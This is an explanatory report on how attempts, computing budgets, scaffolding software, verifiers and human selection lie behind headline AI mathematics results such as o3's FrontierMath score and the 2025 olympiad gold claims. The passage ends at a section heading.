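# Compute, scaffolding and human setup behind headline AI mathematics results

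## What goes into a result besides the model

Since late 2024, AI systems have moved from answering a fraction of the questions on research-level mathematics tests to settling problems that had been open for decades. Public accounts of these results tend to name only the result and the model, which is the trained network built by a company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The model also depends on people, who choose a problem for it, decide how many times it may try and how long each try may last, write software that gives it tools and feedback, set up a way to check its answers, and pick which answers to publish. It is often harder to find out how much each of these contributed than whether the proof is right.

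In July 2026, the South China Morning Post ran the headline *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), about a model from the Chinese company RedNote. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school students and consists of six problems. An AFP story in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, credited two Chinese companies with 100 percent. The RedNote headline gives the exam, the score and the company, but not how many answers the model wrote for each problem, how long it worked, what software ran around it, who marked the answers or what the exercise cost.

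Systems with identical scores can differ on nearly all of these points. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's research laboratory, compared set-ups that had each solved all six problems of the same olympiad, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

| Software and model | Solved | Cost per problem | Time, all six problems |
|---|---|---|---|
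| AxiomProver | 6 of 6 | not reported | about 25 hours |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 6 | $54.37 | about 33 hours |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $21.23 | about 8 hours (model time only) |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $8.07 | under 3 hours |

GPT-5.6 Sol was run inside two sets of software and cost 2.6 times as much in one as in the other. Changing the model inside h1 raised the cost almost sevenfold.

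### Attempts and computing time

An attempt is one complete try by an AI system at one problem, under a stated limit of time or money. Moalla and colleagues point out that one group counts a single call to a model as an attempt, while another counts a run of a whole pipeline. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect includes up to 16 revisions of a proof plan, and one attempt by AxProverBase includes up to 50 rounds of work. Both groups report the outcome as success on a single attempt. The longest successful attempt by another system, h1, ran for 95 hours, or almost four days.

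Parallel sampling means running many attempts at the same problem, then keeping one or combining them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so attempts at the same question can take different routes, and a system that usually fails will sometimes succeed. Test-time compute is a broader term for all the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A developer can use it for more attempts or for longer ones, and which is better depends on the problem and the budget. On five open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, single long attempts by h1 succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included, while groups of three attempts needed $202 to match that rate. With still larger budgets, the groups reached higher success rates.

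These figures are in dollars because companies rarely disclose how much computation their closed models use. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, is no substitute because an output token can cost a hundred times as much as an input token stored from an earlier step.

What repetition alone can do is a matter of simple probability. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

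pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 48 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, and about an 87 percent chance in 100. This measure, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is called pass@k. It comes from research on code-writing models, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the HumanEval benchmark with introducing it. A ranking of models can depend on the choice of k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can move a model's success on one attempt and its success over hundreds of attempts in opposite directions.

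Real attempts are less independent than the formula requires because they share a model, its training and usually a prompt. If the model lacks an idea on the first attempt, it will probably lack it on the thirtieth. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compare attempts at one problem to survey answers from one household, which resemble each other. Suppose a model solves one of ten problems 20 percent of the time and never solves the other nine, so it averages 2 percent per attempt. After 32 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly have solved that one and no others, or 10 percent of the set, while the formula gives 48 percent. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average, any spread in success rates makes the true figure lower than the formula's, which is therefore "an upper bound, not a prediction". In the records they examined, nearly all of the dependence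 came from such differences between problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with a fixed budget, reports a similar split, with one problem solved in all six attempts and most of the others in none.

### Scaffolding

Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model: prompts, tools, memory, loops of checking and revision, and the coordination of several agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps). The scaffolding in h1 is simple by current standards. The model edits a file containing the statement and its unfinished proof. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and remaining goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, a second model call summarizes the session's confirmed progress and failed ideas, and the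 first model starts again from the current file. This repeats until a proof passes or the money runs out.

Even simple loops differ widely in performance. Moalla and colleagues found that, with the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 competition problems and AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, whereas h1 makes local changes and can search Lean's library. Prompts also matter. h1's prompts include lengthy instructions not to give up just because a problem is famous or open. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts under the same limit per attempt. The loops and prompts supply no mathematics specific to the problem, but they are still human work, and a short announcement will credit their effect to the model.

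Elaborate scaffolding does not necessarily explain the successes achieved with it. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, the Numina team built a special workflow in which a coordinator assigned parts of the proof to subordinate agents, with a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. h1, a simple loop designed by Moalla and colleagues, solved the same problem using only GPT-5.2, for $81.52. They argue that new workflows are often introduced together with stronger models or more computing time, which makes it impossible to tell which of them produced the gain. Across 707 problems, they found only two that a specialised system solved and h1, with the same model, did not. They are defending their own design, and many of their comparisons rest on a single run, but one successful run is enough to show that a simple loop can solve a problem.

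### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A success among 32 attempts is useful only if a person or program can recognise it. For questions that ask for an object, such as the tightest packing of circles in a square, developers can use an evaluator, a program (usually written by people) that gives each candidate construction a numerical score. For proofs, they need a verifier to judge whether each proof is correct. The verifier may be a proof checker, another model or a human expert.

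Without a good verifier, a system has to guess which of its own answers to return. It can choose the most common answer, or the one out of n that a selector rates highest, which is called best-of-n. Both methods stop improving early. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites experiments in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising with more samples, while majority voting and selection by a scoring model levelled off well below it. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more samples only increase that answer's lead in the vote. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes producing a right answer from identifying it, and concludes that reliable selection needs an outside signal, such as a test or a proof check.

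How good that signal has to be depends on how rare right answers are. Let a be the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model is right 2 percent of the time and a verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only about 27 percent of the accepted answers are correct. With the same error rates on easier problems, where the model is right half the time, 95 percent of accepted answers are correct. A verifier's good record on textbook exercises is therefore weak evidence about its performance on open problems, where right answers are scarce. Reducing the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts from 5 percent to one in a thousand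 would raise the 27 percent to 95 percent, and the figure approaches 100 percent as that share approaches zero.

### What a Lean check settles

Lean brings b close to zero. Its kernel is a small program that only checks proofs. Lean's documentation explains that a fault in the automation that helps people and models write proofs does not endanger the result, because the kernel checks whatever the automation produces. A careless check can still miss problems, since a file can compile while containing "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step, or an extra axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear complete when the kernel had never approved them. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Lean's manual now advises treating unreviewed AI-generated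 proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it describes a stricter procedure in which someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

A proof that passes formal checking establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, once contained a faulty version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a claim about shapes that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. It omitted a hypothesis that excludes certain pathological spaces. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 found a short disproof of this version. The disproof was valid for the statement as written but had no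 bearing on the conjecture itself.

Errors of this sort are common enough to need routine checks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, reports 291 errors that its contributors have repaired. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, and obtained 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they had a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. These counts are not error rates, because the variants overlap. Some faults come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is also 0. Others come from questions that ask for a value. A system allowed to fill in the answer itself can sometimes answer "what is the smallest such n?" with "the smallest such n", and the proof will pass.

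A missing condition in a formal statement can make a hard problem trivial or a true theorem impossible to prove, so a flawed benchmark may understate a system's ability as easily as overstate it. The best protection is to have other people write and review the statement before any proof exists. Formal Conjectures requires a human reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant field. Mathematicians used one of its existing statements, which nobody could have adjusted to suit the proof, to confirm the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra.

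### Choosing the problems and the outputs

The attempted set is all the problems a system was tried on, including those it failed, and the success rate is the share of that set it solved. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 settled eight of 236 open problems, or 3.4 percent, and that two of the eight needed a corrected statement first. The headline "AI settles eight open problems" would be accurate whether the system had tried 236 problems or ten.

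Selection can also happen before the first attempt. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures about integer sequences that came from a pool of 2,649. An earlier team had asked Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a success rate on the 500 is probably higher than the same system would achieve on the whole pool. It also gives little idea of the system's chances on famous problems, which Gemini was told to avoid.

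After the model has produced its outputs, people decide which ones to check, repair, write up or announce. When the verifier is weak, this filtering can be most of the labour. With the 27 percent figure above, an expert would read almost four accepted proofs for each correct one. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that sites such as the database of Erdős problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for them, and some of the submitters say they are not qualified to do so. Which of these proofs become news stories depends partly on who has time to read them.

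### What a solution costs

If attempts are independent and all cost the same, a system with success rate p needs 1/p of them on average to produce one success. Hence the third formula, which Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use to compare language models:

cost per solution = cost per attempt / success rate

If each attempt costs $10 and 2 percent succeed, a solution costs $500 on average, but a report that counts only the successful run will put the cost at $10. When attempts differ in price, the cost per solution is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of problems solved. *AIChipBench* (2026), which applies this calculation to AI-designed computer chips, adds that the figure is undefined, not zero, when no attempt succeeds.

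Published costs vary severalfold depending on what is counted. Using Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in one attempt each. With up to six attempts per problem, it solved all 12, at $29.01 per problem counting only the successful attempts. A version with four attempts per problem also solved all 12, at $105.82 per problem counting failed attempts too.

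An average can also mislead because systems solve the easy problems first. *The Retry Tax* (2026) distinguishes the average cost of all the tasks a system has completed from the cost of completing one more. The two differed greatly on PutnamBench, where h1, using GPT-5.5, solved 670 of the 672 problems for an average of $9.17, or about $6,200 in total. Eight further attempts at each of the remaining two added an estimated $5,839, nearly as much as the first 670 had cost, even though the benchmark's maintainers had by then corrected the statement of one of the two.

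### What announcements leave out

Tao's essay, based on a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, makes a prediction with the details deliberately left blank: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. People who disagree about AI in mathematics have often filled in each "some" differently. Tao thinks most of the public evidence is poorly suited to settling these disagreements, since "successes are announced and failures are not". The number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the compute and the degree of contamination also frequently go undisclosed. Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or most of it, in material that a model trained on or can look up. Tao doesn't count how often each of these details is missing, and his essay is mainly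 about what mathematicians value. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement that he quotes with approval, asks authors to disclose their tools and computing resources.

Each missing detail rules out a particular conclusion. If a company does not give the number of attempts, an outsider cannot distinguish a model that solves a problem half the time from one that solved it once in fifty tries. Outsiders need the failures to calculate a success rate, and both the failures and the compute to calculate a cost per solution. If the amount of human scaffolding is unknown, they cannot judge how likely another group is to repeat the result with the same model. Contamination is the hardest to check from outside, because a model's release date limits what could have been in its training data but does not show what was. A proof assembled from a largely forgotten paper may be correct and useful, but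 it is evidence of a different ability from a proof that nobody had come close to finding. These are the five things to ask about each announcement, beginning with the score that OpenAI reported for its model o3 in December 2024.

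## OpenAI's o3 and the 25 percent FrontierMath score

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics on which earlier models had scored about 2 percent. In April 2025, the organisation that made the test evaluated the public version of o3 and got about 10 percent. Nobody has shown either figure to be wrong. The two evaluations differed in the model, the computing time and the set of problems, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used.

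### What FrontierMath tested

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it so that models could not have been trained on the solutions. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark's first version, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

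The model submits a short program that returns the final answer, and a second program marks it, so no proof is required. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, which makes lucky guesses very rare. Automatic marking makes it easy to grade many attempts, but it does not assess the reasoning, so a model that spots a pattern in small cases and extrapolates correctly gets the same mark as one that could prove the pattern holds.

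Epoch AI sorted the original problems into three tiers. About a quarter resembled olympiad or undergraduate problems, half resembled graduate examination questions, and a quarter resembled early research. A model could therefore have scored about 25 percent in 2024 by solving every problem in the easiest tier and no others, though there is no evidence that o3 did this. Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, followed in 2025.

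### What OpenAI announced

Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, presented the result on a livestream that Willison (2024) covered in *Live blog*. In a transcript on the note-taking site Coconote, the presenter says that every existing model scored below 2 percent and that o3, "in aggressive test time settings", scored over 25 percent. OpenAI did not explain what made the settings aggressive. They could have involved more attempts, longer attempts, a better way of choosing among answers, or all three.

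OpenAI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed o3 at 25.2 percent and the previous best at 2.0 percent. The o3 column had two shades, and the darker part stopped at roughly 7 percent. Observers interpreted the darker part as the score on a single attempt, and the full column as the score when o3 wrote many answers and submitted the most common one. OpenAI did not confirm that interpretation. If it is right, a single attempt, which was closer to how people would use the model, scored less than a third of the headline figure.

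### Why the released model scored 10 percent

Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025. The released o3 scored about 10 percent, while o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside it, scored between 15 and 19 percent (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's December run, so it could only suggest that OpenAI's higher score for o3 came from more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold or a different selection of problems. OpenAI also attributed the difference to a change in the model itself.

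OpenAI confirmed that the public version of o3 "uses a different model" from the preview, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC Prize is a nonprofit that had tested o3 in December. OpenAI had tuned the public version for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made it more cost-efficient and more useful in general, as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

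OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the level of test-time compute available to the preview, but it has not confirmed the size of the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* advertised answers "typically in under a minute", which is very little time for a problem that takes a specialist hours.

The two evaluations also used different problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from the November 2024 version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI used 290 private problems from the February 2025 version. This difference cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 10 percent on 290 problems means that the released o3 solved about 29. Even if the older set was contained in the newer one and included all 29, o3 would have scored only 16 percent on it. If the 180 also included the ten problems that Epoch AI has made public, and o3 solved all ten, its score would rise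 to 22 percent.

The scaffold is the only factor still unconfirmed, but a similar gap for another model suggests that it mattered. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares two scores for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32 percent of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use the programming language Python. Epoch AI got 11 percent, even though its scaffold also lets models run Python. If "first attempt" means one answer per problem, this threefold gap arose without any voting among answers. But one attempt can include a lot of work, and Epoch AI's scaffold limited that work tightly, stopping each Python calculation after 30 seconds.

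Later experiments with GPT-5, a stronger OpenAI model, give some idea of what these inputs are worth on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a run with the usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem scored 25 percent, and one with ten times the limit scored 29 percent. The same study then ran GPT-5 on every problem 32 times:

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once |
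|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

The first doubling added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then drew ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

These percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so voting among the same answers could not score higher. Thirty-two attempts multiplied GPT-5's score by 1.6, but o3 would have needed a factor of 3.6 to get from about 7 percent to 25. The comparison is loose, because a weaker model may have more problems that it solves only occasionally, and OpenAI may have used far more than 32 attempts. Still, it casts doubt on repeated sampling as the sole explanation for the December score. Longer attempts or better software probably contributed.

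Tools can also change which problems a model solves. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, scored 27 percent on a single run, about the same as GPT-5. Over 16 runs, however, it solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's records had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to search, since some of the problems depend on adapting obscure published results.

### The one test with disclosed sampling

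OpenAI presented a second o3 score on the same livestream, and for this one the number of samples is public. The score was on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 non-public puzzles, first with 6 samples per puzzle and then with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the first cost estimates, which are the basis for the last column.

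| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $20 | $27 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $3,460 | $3,954 |

The 172-fold increase in compute roughly halved the failures, from 24.3 percent to 12.5 percent. In a set of 100 puzzles, that is about 12 more solved for an additional $344,000, or around $29,000 each. The increase amounts to a little more than seven doublings, and each doubling added about 1.6 percentage points on average. An announcement with only the 87.5 percent score would not have shown that six samples were enough to reach 75.7 percent.

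Even these costs are uncertain, because OpenAI had set no price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts them at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that ARC Prize later thought the prices of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, were a better guide. At $30,000 per puzzle in the high setting, each of the 12 extra puzzles would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars.

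*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* attributes the result to "massive trialling", in which a system generates huge numbers of poor solutions until some of them work. That might describe the last 12 points, but it is a poor description of a 75.7 percent score from six samples. A better objection is that o3 had already practised this kind of puzzle extensively. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. This affects comparisons with models that had less practice, but not the comparison between 6 samples and 1,024, which used the same model.

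ARC Prize repeated the test in April 2025 with the released o3, which scored 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. The December preview had scored almost 23 points higher than the medium setting with six samples, and increasing the number of samples to 1,024 had added about half as much. Changes to the model, its training and the length of each attempt can therefore affect scores more than the number of attempts does, and they may also have contributed more to the drop on FrontierMath.

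At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82 percent of those answers were correct. ARC Prize kept this score off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers. It also warned that the score probably overstated the model's ability, since the unanswered puzzles were mostly ones that o3 also failed at weaker settings. If the missing answers were counted as failures, the score would be about 30 percent.

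### Who owned the questions

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owns them, and has their statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

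Hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew this when o3 appeared. Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which it requested before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that the company held most of the solutions.

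The rest came out in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by one of Epoch AI's contractors. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not even to email about the problems. The contractor believed that most of them expected the questions to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not name the company. It had told only some of them.

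Besiroglu also said that the holdout set could be used to check OpenAI's models independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that the organisation was still developing the set, and Epoch AI said in its formal statement that it was "finalizing" it. So when OpenAI announced the 25 percent, nobody had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Glazer thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

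Outside critics were harsher. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of claims about human-level AI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview quoted by Meyer (2025) in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. He wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

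Several LessWrong commenters objected that a promise not to train on the problems does not stop a company from testing experimental models on them every week and keeping the changes that raise the score. This would tune the models to the benchmark without putting any solutions in the training data, and competitors without access to the problems could not do the same. Some commenters wanted the agreement in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

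In the April retest, the released o3 scored about 10 percent on problems for which OpenAI had most of the solutions. A model that had memorised those solutions should have done far better, so the result is evidence against crude contamination, though only indirect evidence about the December preview, which was a different model. The retest provides little evidence about tuning, but extensive tuning is less likely because work on the problems had begun only in about September 2024, leaving little time.

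### FrontierMath scores in late 2026

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, the benchmark on which o3 scored 25 percent, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Converting the 2024 score to the new version would require rerunning the old model. Some of the problems that GPT-5 failed to solve in more than 100 attempts may have had faulty statements or answers, so those failures may not reflect the model's limits.

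Scores on Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the 2024 test, rose sharply in about a year. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version, or 97.6 percent. By 22 September, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI has since introduced a benchmark of open Erdős problems, for which no answer key exists.

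Settings still affect the published numbers. OpenAI's announcement describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's reasoning settings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the Tier 4 score it listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83 within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run. On a set of 41 problems, the drop from 87.8 to 78 percent amounts to four answers. A difference of that size matters when comparing leading models with similar scores, but not when comparing 2024 with 2026.

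OpenAI has not published what GPT-6 Astra's run cost. Epoch AI's rules now cap each problem at one million tokens, input and output combined. At the launch price of $50 per million output tokens, using the whole allowance on output would cost $50 per problem, or $2,050 for all 41. By November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million, which lowers the maximum to $1,640. In December 2024, o3's high-compute setting cost an estimated $3,460 for a single ARC-AGI puzzle.

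## The 2025 olympiad gold scores

Unlike FrontierMath, which marks only final answers, the International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs, which mathematicians read. Contestants get three problems and 4.5 hours on each of two days. Each solution earns up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and a right answer without a proof earns at most one, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025, a gold medal required 35 points, equal to five perfect solutions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold.

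OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that month that one of their models had scored 35 points. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, received 30 points for a system that writes its proofs in Lean. The table compares the conditions for these three results with those for DeepMind's 2024 entry.

| System | Points | Time | Problems supplied in | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | up to three days per problem | formal language | two invited mathematicians |
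| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | 35 | two 4.5-hour sessions | ordinary language | three former medallists |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 | within the 4.5-hour limit | ordinary language | olympiad coordinators |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | 30 | three days | formal language | olympiad organisers |

### DeepMind's silver score in 2024

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad and finished one point below the gold threshold of 29. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

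The systems could not read the exam paper, so people first translated the problems into formal language, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, proved the ones it could, and used those proofs to improve its own language model until it could solve the original. This makes training compute hard to separate from test-time compute, so a count of attempts would greatly understate the compute behind each solution.

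A year later, OpenAI's and Google's models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so they needed no translators. They also worked within the students' time limit, but that limit does not cap the amount of computing. A company with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a model at once in the same 4.5 hours.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI tested an experimental model on the problems itself, without entering the competition, and the researcher Alexander Wei announced the result on 19 July. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, Wei said that the model had worked without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists had marked each proof independently and all agreed on the scores. He credited progress in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". Reinforcement learning is training that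 rewards a model for successful answers.

Wei gave no figures for the compute used. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model wrote one proof per problem or thousands, or how it chose the one that the medallists read. The model failed on problem 6, which only six contestants solved completely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the model recognized that it lacked the right answer. If so, the model had some ability to judge its own work, which is important for a system that has to choose among its own drafts.

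Olympiad coordinators officially graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said most of Google's proofs were easy to follow. Google also disclosed more about its preparations. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a mode called parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. Google had given this version of Gemini extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on approaching olympiad questions. Willison (2025) adds that Gemini used no tools or internet access.

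Google did not say how many parallel lines of thought Gemini used, how large the collection was or how the hints were worded. It said Gemini had "access to" the collection, which leaves open whether Gemini could consult the solutions during the exam or had only learned from them beforehand. Learning from them beforehand would be unremarkable, since students also prepare with worked solutions and general advice, but students can't consult such material during the exam.

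### ByteDance's three days, and four more

Seed-Prover's certified score depended on the submission deadline. The organisers had invited ByteDance to take part and required all submissions by 18 July. After three days of computing, Seed-Prover had solved problems 2 to 5 and earned 2 points on problem 1, for a certified score of 30 and a silver medal. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research team, then left the system running on problem 1, and it found a complete proof after four more days. Full marks for that proof would raise the total to 35.

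The abstract of ByteDance's paper, *Seed-Prover* (2025), reports five solved problems, while its results table separates the four solved in time from the fifth. Both counts are accurate, but someone who reads only the abstract could think ByteDance's result equaled Google's. The problem solved late was also the one that people found easiest.

ByteDance's experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for a value, another ByteDance model proposed candidate answers before the translation. A separate geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds after people had formulated it. The remaining problems took far more work, which ByteDance described in unusual detail.

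Seed-Prover has three settings. In the light setting, it makes 8 to 16 attempts at a proof and revises each up to 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages. That makes 64 to 256 drafts and takes an hour or two. This was enough to solve one problem from the 2022 olympiad that took 8,192 drafts without revision, at least 32 times as many.

The medium setting adds a second loop. When the main proof depends on a lemma, or intermediate result, that the system has failed to prove, it runs a separate light-setting search on that lemma. The system solved Problem 5 at this setting.

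Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy setting. In this setting, the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or refute each one in the light setting, collecting thousands of proved facts over several days. It then ranks these facts, discards the irrelevant and trivial ones, and gives a few hundred of the best to the medium setting, which attempts the main proof. If every conjecture used its full allowance, the first stage alone would take between 320,000 and 1.28 million drafts per problem. The true number is probably lower, because easy conjectures succeed early. Lean checks this output, which would be too much for human markers to sort through, so people only had to look at the final proof.

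ByteDance gave no figure for the hardware or the cost. In December 2025 it released a successor that proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, according to AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Launches Seed Prover 1.5 Model for Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. By then ByteDance's own proofs had been online for months, so the shorter time may be partly due to contamination as well as to a better system.

The company Harmonic also solved five problems in Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) explains that Harmonic's system searches for a proof one step at a time, guided by a model that reasons in ordinary language, whereas Seed-Prover drafts a whole proof and repairs it.

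### An unusual set of problems

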